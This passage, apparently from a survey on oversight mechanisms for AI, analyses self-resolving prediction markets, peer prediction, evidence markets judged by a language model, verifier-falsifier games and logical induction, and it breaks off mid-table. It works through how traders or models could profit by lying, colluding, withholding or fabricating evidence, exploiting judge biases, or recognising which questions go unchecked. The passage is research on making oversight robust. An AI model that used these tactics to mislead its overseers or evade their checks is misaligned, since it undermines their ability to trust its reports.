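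Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prior the biggest barrier to practical use. They proved that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium without it if the pools of participants and experts are large and come from the same varied population. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and neither reading another answer nor switching to another model's prior can change an answer's probability by more than a factor of 2.7. By their formula, 1,311 participants and as many experts are then enough to limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% confidence. Their training experiment had four participants. Smaller pools than the formula gives may also work, but the theorem does not cover them.

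### How the market settles itself

For a yes-or-no question, the design that Srinivasan and colleagues prefer works like this:

1. The sponsor publishes an opening probability.
2. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier forecast and replaces the current one once.
3. After each forecast, the market ends with probability *α*.
4. The last *k* traders receive a flat fee. The last forecast, *r*, settles the payments of everyone before them.

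A trader who moved the forecast from *q*ₜ₋₁ to *q*ₜ receives

$$R_t = b\left[r\log\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}\right]$$

This is the cross-entropy market scoring rule, which averages the ordinary LMSR payment over the two outcomes, using the last forecast as the probability of "yes". With *b* = 100, the earlier trader's move from 0.30 to 0.60 gained 69.3 if the outcome was "yes" and lost 56.0 if it was "no". If the last forecast is 0.80, the trader now receives 0.8 × 69.3 − 0.2 × 56.0, or 44.3. If it is 0.30, the trader loses 18.4. Because one forecast settles every payment, the sponsor's loss on the scored trades remains bounded, as in an ordinary LMSR.

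Because the market ends at random, traders do not know whose forecast will settle it, and the last trader finds out too late to exploit their position. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda, calls this the clever trick of the design. The sponsor sets *α* to 1/(*T* + *k*) for a market that lasts *T* + *k* traders on average. With *T* = 20 and *k* = 45, *α* is 1/65, and each trader has about an even chance of receiving only the flat fee. A sponsor with access to *k* trusted forecasters could instead put them at the end.

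### When a lie changes the settlement

The sponsor needs those *k* traders in between because a trader's report can influence the forecast that settles it. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market opens at 0.50 and the first trader has a signal (a piece of private information) that leads to a belief of either 0.49 or 0.99. The second and last trader knows almost nothing. Suppose the first trader believes 0.49. If they report it honestly, the last forecast will be about 0.49, and with *b* = 1 they earn almost nothing. If they claim 0.99, the last trader believes them and also reports about 0.99, so the first trader earns about 0.64. If the true outcome settled the market, the same lie would lose 1.66 on average.

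Hiding the report from the last trader can make traders hedge their own reports towards the prior. The sponsor could hide it by running two separate markets on the same question and settling each by the other's last forecast. Suppose a claim has a 10% prior probability and signals are right 80% of the time. A trader who sees a "yes" should put the probability at 0.31. But if the other market had only one trader, that trader probably saw a "no" and reported 0.03. Averaging over both possible signals, the first trader expects the other market's forecast to be 0.135 and earns most by reporting that number. Separate markets also split the available information between two prices.

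Both distortions shrink as the last trader learns more from other people. The proof of this rests on five assumptions:

- All traders start with the same prior.
- They update by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payment.
- Different signals lead to different beliefs, so a later trader can work out from an honest forecast what its author saw.
- The signals are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed.
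- Every trader's signal is informative to at least some minimum degree, and no signal is conclusive.

Two numbers express the last assumption. Every possible signal has a probability of at least *η* whichever answer is true. And *δ* measures how well the least informative signal separates the answers, through the limit

$$\sum_x \sqrt{\Pr(x\mid \text{yes})\,\Pr(x\mid \text{no})} \;\leq\; 1-\delta$$

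The sum is 1 for an uninformative signal and approaches 0 as the signal becomes conclusive. For a yes-or-no signal that is right with probability *a*, the sum is 2√(*a*(1 − *a*)) and *η* is 1 − *a*.

Write Δ for the difference between what a trader believes and what they expect the last forecast to be. Theorem 1 of the paper limits this distortion when the last trader has seen *k* further signals:

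$$|\Delta| \;\leq\; \frac14\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)(1-\delta)^k$$

With signals that are right 80% of the time, the limit is 0.9375 × 0.8ᵏ. It first falls below 0.01 at *k* = 21.

For example, suppose the price is 0.50 and signals are right 70% of the time. A trader sees a "no", so their honest forecast is 0.30, but they report 0.70 as if they had seen a "yes". Later traders believe the report and add their own signals honestly.

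| Later signals | Last forecast the liar expects | Distortion | Limit from Theorem 1 | Expected payment for lying, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.476 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.504 | 0.204 | 0.308 | −0.084 |
| 10 | 0.414 | 0.114 | 0.199 | −0.160 |
| 20 | 0.339 | 0.039 | 0.083 | −0.223 |
| 45 | 0.303 | 0.003 | 0.009 | −0.254 |

In every row, this trader earns 0.082 on average by reporting honestly. A single later signal is enough to make lying earn less than that, even though the lie would still distort the last forecast by 0.345. The liar can move the last forecast only part of the way towards 0.70 and is penalized for the remaining gap.

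### How many later signals are enough

Limiting the distortion and making honesty pay best are therefore different requirements. Theorem 2 deals with the second, for traders whom the sponsor pays by cross-entropy alone, without subtracting the previous forecast's score. Honesty is strictly best if

$$k > \frac{1}{-\log(1-\delta)}\,\log\left(\frac{\left|\log\frac{y(1-\eta)^2}{(1-y)\,\eta^2}\right|\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)}{8\,(\eta(1-\eta)\tau)^2}\right)$$

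where *y* is the prior probability of "yes". The new quantity, *τ*, measures how far apart a trader's two most similar signals are, as the gap between their log likelihood ratios. If two signals lead to almost the same belief, a trader risks little by reporting one as the other, so the last trader needs more information to make even that small lie unprofitable.

| Each signal is right | Later signals that keep the distortion under 0.01 | Later signals that make honesty strictly best, at even prior odds |
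|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 45 | 14 |
| 80% of the time | 21 | 9 |
| 90% of the time | 11 | 7 |

A sponsor who does not know *τ* can use the limit on the distortion to cap anyone's gain from lying. Srinivasan and colleagues prove similar results for the market's actual payments. They conclude that, with enough later traders, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and to believe that everyone before them did so.

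The guarantee is weaker at extreme prices, where a few more signals barely move a well-informed forecast. Suppose many earlier traders have pushed the price to 0.9999, signals are right 70% of the time and 14 more are to come. A trader who sees another "yes" would earn about 0.00002 by reporting honestly with *b* = 1, and twice that by pretending to have seen a "no". These amounts are tiny, but they show that no fixed *k* makes honesty strictly best at every price. When Srinivasan and colleagues set *k* by capping the gain from lying, they exclude prices very close to 0 and 1.

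When supervising AI systems, the harder assumption to meet is that the traders' signals are independent. Forty-five language models with correlated errors provide far fewer than 45 independent signals. If they all share a misconception, the last forecast will contain it, and a trader who recognizes the error will lose money by forecasting against it.

*Carroll Mechanisms* describes the self-resolving market as the clearest candidate yet for solving the problem it poses, getting traders to reveal what is relevant, but identifies the assumption of a shared prior as a concern. Suppose traders come from two populations with different priors. It cannot be an equilibrium for each population to dismiss the other as noise and push the price back to its own view, because a trader from one may have to accept settlement by a trader from the other. Honest reporting may not be an equilibrium either. If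 half of the traders believe 0.20, half believe 0.80 and neither half persuades the other, the last honest forecast averages 0.50. Every scored trader would then do best to report 0.50, even though nobody believes it.

### Other things traders could agree on

Even when all five assumptions hold, honesty is only one of several equilibria. If everyone expects the last forecast to be 0.50 whatever happens, each trader does best by reporting 0.50. Srinivasan and colleagues cannot remove this equilibrium, but their payments make it unattractive because a trader who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing. Only the first trader can earn anything, by moving the forecast from the opening probability to the agreed number. In the basic peer prediction scheme, by contrast, uninformative reports paid better than honest ones.

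The model leaves out the cost of gathering information. With *b* = 100 and a price of 0.50, a signal that is right 70% of the time earns a scored trader 8.2 on average. If examining the question costs 10, the trader does better to copy the last forecast and earn zero. At a price of 0.99, the same signal is worth only 0.3, so the incentive to examine the question shrinks as the price approaches 0 or 1. Yet the proof relies on late traders to contribute new information. Srinivasan and colleagues leave costly effort to future work.

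Traders could also swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". This pays exactly as much as honesty, but Srinivasan and colleagues think people are very unlikely to coordinate on it. A worse equilibrium appears if the sponsor pays traders sooner by settling each forecast against the one a fixed, even number of places later. Traders can then alternate between forecasting 0 and 1. Each trader completely reverses the previous forecast and matches the forecast that settles their own, which earns an unlimited reward. Settling every forecast against a single last forecast prevents this.

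The argument about long and short answers suggests a more plausible failure. Suppose the question is whether a mathematical proof is correct, and traders can tell 70% of the time by working through it. They can tell at a glance whether it looks polished 90% of the time. If everyone treats "yes" as meaning "polished", the same theorems hold, but for a different question. With *b* = 100 and even odds, the first trader can expect to earn 36.8 for a forecast about polish and 8.2 for one about correctness. The payment rule doesn't specify which question to answer, so the sponsor has to hope that traders take the question literally.

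### Manipulators and bubbles

Some traders may care more about the final price than about their payment. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), the blogger Peter McCluskey compares the design with an earlier idea in which the market price at some moment settles all bets. Under that earlier idea, a manipulator can push the price anywhere, and nobody can count on a reward for pushing it back. With a random last trader, McCluskey estimates that *M* manipulators among *N* traders distort the settlement with probability *M*/*N*. He finds this somewhat concerning but considers it an important improvement, because manipulation becomes expensive if the market attracts many honest traders.

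The estimate counts only the cases in which a manipulator trades last. The honest equilibrium requires traders to believe earlier reports, so a manipulator who trades shortly before the end can also shift the final forecast. In the example with signals that are right 70% of the time, a lie followed by five honest traders still shifted the last forecast by 0.204. The proof also assumes that each person trades only once. Someone who can open many accounts can raise *M* at will, and a single developer could run many copies of a model.

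McCluskey also doubts the assumption that there will be honest traders. The assumption seems reasonable if there is even a very small chance that ground truth will settle the market, but shakier if everyone knows that the last forecast will. The scheme should be most useful where later traders will know more. McCluskey's example is a question in the spring of 2020 about whether a social media site should suppress claims that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak. Evidence has improved since then without settling the matter, so paying traders in 2020 for predicting a later estimate would have been useful. McCluskey expects such a market to be pointless where nobody will ever know more, as with the question of how many angels fit on the head of a pin.

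Lehmann raises a more basic objection to a similar design by Ahlstrom-Vij, in which an asset pays the closing price of a market that ends at a random time. Lehmann argues that such a market is a bubble because the asset has no fundamental value. Its worth depends on the last buyer's opinion, which need not depend on the facts. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that people prefer to tell the truth, so honesty is the obvious strategy to coordinate on when no other stands out. Lehmann sees no other reason to expect these markets to work.

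Srinivasan and colleagues offer a partial reply. In their honest equilibrium, the last forecast combines everyone's information about the question, so each trader has a reason to forecast the truth. But that reason disappears if traders stop expecting one another to be honest. The theorem shows that honesty sustains itself once established, but not that traders will reach it. In experiments on peer prediction, some groups of people reported honestly and others colluded.

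### Checking a few questions

A small chance of an independent check ties the price to what traders believe about the claim itself. Suppose all traders believe that a claim has a 70% chance of being true, but the price is stuck at 0.50. The sponsor checks a random 10% of questions against ground truth and settles the rest by the last forecast. A trader who expects the last forecast to stay at 0.50 should report 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.50, or 0.52. If the trader expects the last trader to reason the same way, the best report is 0.538, and after ten rounds of such reasoning it is 0.63. A trader's best report equals the last forecast they expect only at 0.70.

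Any chance of a check therefore removes the equilibrium at 0.50 in principle. But traders have little incentive to move the price away from 0.50 when checks are rare and they don't expect much reasoning from one another. With *b* = 100, the trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.52 expects to gain only 0.08.

The sponsor could instead pay a flat fee on the unchecked questions, with no peer comparison. The trader would then report 0.70 immediately and expect to gain 0.82, ten times as much. A flat fee does not depend on the report, so only the checked questions affect what the trader reports, and on those a proper scoring rule rewards honesty whatever the other traders do. Lehmann notes that this holds even when a check is unlikely. For instance, a sponsor could ask for forecasts about ten studies when somebody might repeat at least one.

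Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that, for every peer-prediction scheme they examined, the flat fee needs no more checks than a mixture of checks and peer prediction. Take the reviewers who are right 80% of the time, and suppose that reading an answer costs them 0.05 and a correct verdict on a checked answer pays 1. Reading raises their chance of being correct from 0.5 to 0.8, so under the flat fee they will read if the sponsor checks at least 17% of answers. Now suppose that unchecked answers pay 1 for agreeing with another reviewer. If all reviewers always say "right", they earn 1 on each unchecked answer, while honest reviewers agree only 68% of the time. The sponsor has to check 60% of answers before honest reviewers earn as much, after the cost of reading, as reviewers who always say "right".

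Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the general conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. Gao and colleagues let people choose only between high and low effort, and asked how many checks it takes to get high effort. Xu and colleagues let effort vary continuously, and compare schemes by how much the sponsor must pay for a given level of effort. They cite earlier simulations in which peer prediction motivated people who were already working reasonably hard about as well as checking 20% of their tasks did. Peer prediction could therefore save a sponsor a lot of money where expert checks cost far more than ordinary reviews.

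However, Xu and colleagues assume that people honestly report whatever they find, so their measure concerns laziness, not deception. A developer who worries that models will mislead has more reason to prefer the flat fee with checks. A developer can also compensate for rare checks with larger rewards. Checking 1% of answers at 100 times the reward gives the same average incentive as checking all of them. Xu and colleagues point out that sponsors usually cannot make people pay for bad work, which rules out harsh penalties, but a developer can freely give a model a large negative reward.

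All these results require that the trader cannot tell which questions the sponsor will check. This is hard to arrange in scalable oversight, where some questions are too difficult for anyone to check. If a model can recognise those questions, checking the easier ones gives it no reason to be honest about the rest. The flat fee would then pay it the same for any answer to a difficult question, and the self-resolving market would again base its reward entirely on the last forecast.

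## Proofs about markets settled by evidence or by a game

A forecast used to settle other forecasts is still an opinion, but people can often check a small part of a question they can't check as a whole, such as whether a model answers one test question correctly. Two designs use such parts to settle bets. Hossain and colleagues have traders supply them as evidence, while Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have the two sides of a bet play a game that ends in something people can check.

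### A lottery weighted by the evidence

Suppose a company wants to know which of several language models is best at reviewing contracts. Traders in an evidence market can forecast the winner, submit test questions with their answers, or do both. Once the market has accepted *K* questions, it closes and draws the winner at random. Model *i*, which answers a share *θ*ᵢ of them correctly, wins with probability

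$$\frac{e^{\theta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j/\tau}}$$

The sponsor chooses the temperature, *τ*. When *τ* is close to zero, the model with the most support almost always wins. When *τ* is large, every model has nearly the same chance.

The payments follow the LMSR with one change: the liquidity parameter *b* falls as the evidence improves. If *r*ₜ is the probability that trader *t* gave to the eventual winner, and *b*ₜ is the liquidity after that trader's evidence, the trader receives

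$$b_t \log r_t - b_{t-1}\log r_{t-1}$$

A trader who submits no evidence leaves *b* unchanged and gets the ordinary LMSR payment. A trader who submits evidence without changing the forecast still earns something, because the logarithm of a probability is negative and a smaller *b* brings the score closer to zero. For example, if a test question lowers *b* from 100 to 99 in a market with two models and a price of 0.50, its contributor earns 0.69 whichever model wins. At a price of 0.95, the contributor earns 0.05 if the favourite wins and 3.00 if it loses, or 0.20 on average. Contributors therefore earn most on average when the market is least certain, and an expert who dislikes gambling can submit evidence without risking a loss.

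The sponsor pays for all this, up to the same cap as in an ordinary LMSR that opens with the same *b*. For two models and an opening *b* of 100, the cap is 69.3. If the evidence lowers *b* to 40 and the winner's price ends at 0.88, the sponsor pays 64.2. Without the evidence, the same price movement would have cost the sponsor 56.5.

How far *b* falls depends on a measure of quality that the sponsor chooses. For comparing models, Hossain and colleagues suggest scoring each question by the number of models that fail it divided by the number that pass it, or zero if none pass. With four models, a question scores 3 if only one can answer it, 1 if two can, and 0 if all four can. This pays traders to find where the models differ, and gives them no reason to submit questions that every model gets right. If two models both handle 99% of ordinary contracts, the evidence may come entirely from the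 other 1%. The company would learn where each model fails, but not how often those failures would matter in its own work.

Trading in shares means that new evidence can move the price the wrong way. If traders hold 40 more shares in model A than in model B, A's price is 0.60 at *b* = 100. New evidence that halves *b* raises that price to 0.69 before anyone trades, even if all of it favours B. The next trader can then profit by correcting the price.

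### Paying for honesty with noise

If an outside event settles the market, traders do best by submitting all their evidence, because it cannot change the outcome and each useful piece earns them money. But if the evidence itself settles the market, a trader who has bet on A may want to hide a test that favours B.

Suppose the market closes at 100 tests, each passed by exactly one of A and B. A trader holds a test that B passes. If the trader submits it, the final count will be 60 to 40 in A's favour. If the trader withholds it, someone else will submit a test that A passes instead, and the count will be 61 to 39. The price is 0.50, *b* is 100, and submitting the test would lower *b* to 99.

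| | *τ* = 0.1 | *τ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning at 60 to 40 | 0.881 | 0.550 |
| A's chance of winning at 61 to 39 | 0.900 | 0.555 |
| Trader's expected payment for submitting the test and forecasting honestly | 33.1 | 1.19 |
| Trader's expected payment for withholding the test and forecasting honestly | 36.9 | 0.60 |
| A's chance of winning if A passes every test and B fails every test | over 0.999 | 0.731 |

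At the lower temperature, withholding the test gains the trader 3.7. At the higher temperature, the shift in A's chances is only 0.005, and the payment for the evidence exceeds the advantage of hiding it. But the lottery now picks the worse-supported model 45% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues prove a general limit on this kind of influence. If a trader holds *m* pieces of evidence, withholding some of them changes the probabilities of the alternatives by at most

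$$\frac{m}{\tau K}$$

in total, adding up the changes for every alternative. With two alternatives, each probability can therefore change by at most half this amount. The limit does not depend on which alternative the evidence supports. A sponsor only has to estimate how much the best-supplied trader might hold, and can then raise *τ* until that trader has little influence.

Full and honest reporting is therefore within some small amount *ε* of the best a trader can do, and the sponsor can make *ε* as small as desired. But a small *ε* can require a lot of noise. For the trader with one test in 100, the formula in the proof allows a gain from withholding of up to 7.1 at *τ* = 1. Lowering that limit to 1 takes a temperature of about 4.7, at which a model with 60% support wins 51% of the time. These are worst-case figures, and in the example the trader already prefers honesty at *τ* = 1. A sponsor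 can also reduce each trader's influence by collecting more evidence. With 10,000 tests, the limit is 3.4 even at *τ* = 0.1, but someone has to check all of those tests.

A high temperature also changes what the price means. At *τ* = 1, traders are forecasting the lottery, so a price of 0.55 may reflect near-certainty that A will finish with 60% support. *Markets That Explain Themselves*, a post from Gensyn, where two of the four authors work, says the sponsor should take the answer from the evidence and use the lottery only to work out payments. If traders have submitted all their evidence, a count of 60 to 40 shows that A has more support, however noisy the lottery is.

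That answer relies on the evidence being a fair sample, which the theorem does not guarantee. Hossain and colleagues assume that traders already have their evidence, and leave the cost of acquiring it to later work. A trader who has bet on A could search only for tests that A passes and submit every one of them. The count would then favour A even though the trader had withheld nothing.

### Who checks the evidence

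The proofs also do not cover fabricated evidence, which a high temperature cannot make harmless. Suppose 80 genuine tests split 48 to 32 in A's favour, and a trader adds 20 invented tests that favour B, making the count 48 to 52. At *τ* = 1, A's chance in the lottery falls only from 0.55 to 0.49, but a sponsor who takes the answer from the evidence will now choose B, the wrong model.

Other traders would make poor checkers. Someone who has bet on A wants to reject tests that favour B. Someone who plans to submit evidence later wants to reject everything, because each accepted test uses up part of the reward. Hossain and colleagues therefore propose a language model as the judge:

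1. The judge reads each submission along with the evidence already accepted, and accepts or rejects it with reasons.
2. For a limited time, any trader can challenge the decision by putting up a stake. An auction decides who gets to do so.
3. The challenger writes a counterargument, and the judge decides again with the whole exchange in view.
4. If the judge changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise the challenger loses the stake.

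The challenger is in effect betting on what the judge will conclude. With a stake of 10 and a reward of 2, a challenge is profitable on average only if it has more than an 83% chance of changing the judge's mind. A trader who is certain that the judge is wrong, but sees only an even chance of persuading it, loses 4 on average. The surviving mistakes will tend to be those the judge would repeat after hearing the objection. Hubinger's market making has the same weakness when H remains convinced of something false.

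Hossain and colleagues accept that the judge is a central point of failure and expect its errors to become rarer as models improve. Gensyn adds that checking evidence is much easier than producing it, and that ordinary markets rely on judges too. Its example is a 2025 bet on the exchange Polymarket about whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. The answer changed from "yes" to "no" over nine days of disputes, which holders of a digital token settled in a vote weighted by their holdings.

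Evidence is easiest to check when it is a question with a known answer. Gensyn also proposes evidence markets on whether a scientific result will replicate and whether a policy worked. In those markets, the judge has to decide what each study shows and whether it is credible, so the judge's ability matters much more.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make this loose kind of judgement. Ten AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by a model. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of these proposals, and a model scores by choosing the one that a researcher preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%. The other models did no better than chance, within the margin of error. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would share the original researcher's preference 77% of the time.

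Some of the models' errors came from how the researchers presented the proposals. Reversing the order of a pair changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A trader who found such biases in a market's judge could use them to get weak evidence accepted.

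An unreliable judge can settle a market incorrectly. Suppose that 60 of 100 studies really support policy A and 40 support policy B. If the judge reads each study correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors, A will get 52 votes on average, and B will win about 30% of the time. If the judge is right 77% of the time, B will win about 8% of the time. Independent errors would largely cancel if the market collected thousands of studies, but shared errors, such as a preference for studies written in a certain style, would not.

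*TASTE* is an imperfect stand-in for this task because it measures agreement with people on proposals whose true value nobody knows. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used little text to reason and could not search the web. Fable 5 did improve with effort, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

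A more basic obstacle is that the researchers themselves disagree. Before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases, two researchers rating the same proposals agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussing ratings in pairs did not by itself raise agreement with researchers outside the pair. Agreement rose to 68% only for ratings that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about, and the 77% figure also required a wide gap in scores. When experts disagree this much about individual pieces of evidence, replacing the model with a human judge would not settle the market reliably.

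### Betting on a claim that no observation settles

Some claims cause trouble even if all the evidence is genuine and the judge makes no mistakes. One example is the claim that a certain computer program never halts, i.e. that it would run for ever. Running the program for long enough will refute the claim if the program does halt, but no amount of running will prove that it never halts.

A market can handle the claim that a program never halts by paying the buyer a dollar immediately and taking it back if the program halts. But that doesn't work for the claim that a program halts on every input, because nobody can try every input, and a program that is still running on one of them might halt later.

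Checking ever larger samples can give the wrong answer for such claims. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example equivalent to the claim that there is a largest whole number. The claim is false, but every finite check supports it, because there is a largest number from 1 to 100, and also from 1 to a million. They also prove that no computer procedure can calculate payments that always approach the right value for claims with four or more alternating layers of "some" and "every".

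Their alternative is a game between a verifier and a falsifier, adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The players work through the claim in order. The falsifier chooses a finite set of cases for each "every", and the verifier chooses a finite set of candidates for each "some". In the example of the largest number, the verifier has to name candidates, and the falsifier wins by naming a number one higher than the largest of them.

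A trader bets that a program never halts by buying the verifier's side. At a price of 0.70, the verifier puts in 70 cents, the falsifier puts in 30 cents, and the winner takes the dollar. The falsifier names some step numbers, and somebody runs the program to see whether it has halted by any of those steps. If the claim is instead that a program halts on every input, the falsifier first names some inputs, and the verifier replies with the number of steps to allow. Somebody then runs the program on those inputs for that many steps to see whether it halts.

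The same idea could apply to an AI system's claim that its code works on every input. The falsifier would be a second system that looks for an input that makes the code fail. A supervisor would only need to check that input, which is much easier than inspecting all the code.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh analyse an idealised market in which every possible efficient trading program eventually takes part. Each program starts with limited money and has its own way of playing the game. They prove that the price of every claim converges. The limit is 1 if the verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable falsifier, and 0 if the falsifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable verifier.

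The proof first shows that no trader can make unlimited profits while keeping losses bounded. At the market's prices, purchases of a claim match purchases of its opposite, so the traders as a group win exactly as many games as they lose. Suppose the verifier has a winning strategy but the price keeps falling below 0.90. A trader who knew the strategy could keep buying the verifier's side whenever this happened, making at least 10 cents on each dollar of winnings. Since no trader can do that forever, the price must eventually stop falling below 0.90. The same argument works for any number below 1.

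The theorem implies that the halting examples are settled correctly in the long run. If a program halts on every input, the verifier can win by running it on any input the falsifier names and counting the steps. If the program runs forever on some input, a falsifier who names that input always wins.

But a claim can be true without giving the verifier a computable way to win. Take, for example, the claim "Every program has a time limit such that, if it is still running at that limit, it will run forever." This is true because the limit for a program that halts can be the step at which it halts, and any limit works for a program that never halts. A verifier who could always name the limit could tell which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in all cases. The falsifier has no strategy that always wins either. The price of such a claim will settle at some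 value, but the theorem does not determine which.

Real traders also have to pay to find good moves. Suppose everyone believes a program has a 30% chance of halting, and searching for the step where it halts would cost 20 cents for each dollar bet. The falsifier's side is then worth at most 10 cents, and the verifier's side is worth 70 cents. The two sides are worth at most 80 cents together, but the winner takes a dollar, so nobody will bet unless a sponsor adds the missing 20 cents. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a separate market for hiring players, which would price the cost of playing separately. They also note that a sponsor cannot simply run the LMSR here, because an automated market maker would have to play the game against its customers.

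The game cannot end for a claim that no future observation will settle directly, such as "Bob committed the crime". Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that such claims are still useful because they help predict things people can observe, such as whether evidence against Bob will turn up. They leave the design of a market for these claims as an open problem.

### Prices that nobody can exploit for ever

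Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an earlier way to price mathematical claims. It deals with logical uncertainty, the uncertainty of a reasoner who has not finished calculating. For example, the trillionth digit of a number may already be fixed, but until someone calculates it, a reasoner can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of about 0.1.

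The algorithm simulates a prediction market in mathematical statements. A computer program steadily lists everything that some formal theory can prove, and a share in a statement is worth a dollar once the statement appears on the list. If the theory has proved that at least one of two statements is true, a pair of shares, one in each statement, must be worth at least a dollar, even though nobody knows which will pay. Traders can place only orders that could not put them into debt under any combination of truth values consistent with the proofs so far.

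Each day, one more trading program joins with a small budget. The algorithm combines all the permitted orders and looks for prices at which the combined demand is almost zero. At these prices, the traders as a group can gain almost nothing. If one trader could make unlimited profits, its growing wealth would eventually give the whole group unlimited profits too, which these prices prevent. So no trader that runs efficiently, meaning in polynomial time, can exploit the market without limit.

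The two schemes can give different prices to the claim that a program never halts, if the claim is true but the formal theory has no proof of it. Logical induction keeps the probabilities of both the claim and its opposite above zero, so the price stays below 1 even in the long run. In the game market the price approaches 1, because the falsifier can never name a step at which the program halts. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh see logical induction's reliance on a formal theory as a weakness. This reliance also makes the method hard to extend to claims about the physical world, where there is no list of proofs to settle the bets.

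Logical induction guarantees good prices only in the limit because it rules out only unlimited profit. A trader who makes a million dollars from bad prices and then never profits again does not count as exploiting the market. Good traders may also take a long time to gain influence. The starting budgets must add up to a finite amount, so later traders start with very little. If trader number 40 starts with 2⁻⁴⁰ dollars, less than a trillionth of a dollar, and doubles its money with every bet, it needs 40 successful bets before it has one dollar to move prices with.

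No algorithm can compute, for every claim, a day by which the game market's price will be within 0.1 of its final value. If the claim is that a certain program never halts, the final value is 1 if the program never halts and 0 if it does. Anyone who could compute the day could therefore run the market until then and tell from the price whether the program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

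A developer who trains a model on a question's price needs that price to be accurate when it is used, but neither theorem limits how wrong it can be at that time. The guarantees also cover only traders that are efficient in the technical sense, and finding the prices for logical induction requires a brute-force search through fractions that would be far too slow for practical use.

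## Experiments and experience with human traders

The proofs about self-resolving markets don't show whether real traders would come to expect honesty from one another. In several experiments, researchers paid people based on how their forecasts or reports compared with other people's, mostly on questions whose answers the researchers could check. Some groups did about as well as people paid for being right, but others learned within minutes to ignore what they knew.

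### Markets settled by their own closing price

In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) ran ten pairs of markets with six traders. In each round they split the six at random into two groups of three, and both groups forecast the chance of drawing a black ball from the same urn. Traders received five samples from the urn, a minute apart. One market paid according to the true share of black balls. The other paid according to its own closing price, and it closed at a random moment one to two minutes after the last sample. The traders knew which kind of market they were in.

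The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Most of the gap comes from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% and the true share was 28%. Without that round the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. In the other nine rounds, the two closing prices differed by about 10 percentage points on average.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had predicted something like this. Traders who can't talk to one another need something to coordinate on, and the only thing they can all be sure they share is the question itself. Each should therefore expect the others to take it at face value. One trader later gave the same explanation unprompted, saying it wasn't clear what anyone could do except follow the samples and assume the others were doing so too.

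Six people and twenty markets are far too few to show that the two kinds of market generally behave alike, as Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge. The same people alternated between them, so habits from one may have carried over to the other. Two of the six could not clearly explain the difference in payment when asked two days later. The instructions also told traders that the closing price represented the market's judgement "in light of the samples", which points them towards the honest equilibrium. An urn also offers traders little else to coordinate on, because it has nothing like a proof's polished appearance.

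Two other comparisons had similar results. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, later found that prices moved together more closely in matched pairs of markets than in random pairs, and that the two kinds of market were about equally accurate on average. Before both experiments, Slamka, Jank and Skiera (2012), in *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation*, had compared three ways of paying traders that do not depend on an outcome. All three forecast almost as well as an ordinary market, and their prices and trading volumes were very similar to its own except in the last few hours of trading.

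One would expect trouble at the end of trading. Suppose an LMSR market with *b* = 100 settles at its closing price. A trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.90 in the last second earns 36.8, whatever the truth is. If somebody else has time to move it back to 0.50, the trader loses 51.1. To make such last-second bets risky, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams closed their markets at random times and did not tell traders even the range of possible closing times.

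### Groups that learned to ignore what they knew

The largest of these experiments had a much less encouraging result. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,988 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play 861 games. About half of the games paid players by peer prediction.

The players were children collecting sweets on Halloween. A group visited a house that was equally likely to be type A or type B, without knowing which, and each player privately received one sweet. Type A houses gave out M&M's 20% of the time and type B houses 70% of the time, and the other sweets were gummy bears. Each player then told a clown which sweet they had received, and the clown paid them according to how their claim compared with the others'. The players could not talk to each other, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had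 claimed. Most games lasted 20 rounds.

Under the first payment rule, a player whose claim matched another's earned $1.50 if both said M&M's and $1.20 if both said gummy bears. If the claims differed, the player earned $0.10 for saying M&M's and $0.30 for saying gummy bears. If the others are honest, a player who received M&M's can expect to earn $0.92 for saying so and $0.67 for lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if everyone always says M&M's, everyone earns $1.50.

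Gao and colleagues then tried to discourage that kind of agreement. The second rule paid the same for agreeing on either sweet, to make it harder for players to settle on one. The third and fourth rules compared each player with all three others in a group of four. Under the third, a player could always gain by breaking a unanimous agreement. Under the fourth, players earned almost nothing if they all agreed.

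| Payment rule | Pay per round if all name the same sweet | Expected pay per round if all are honest | Games that ended in an uninformative agreement | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
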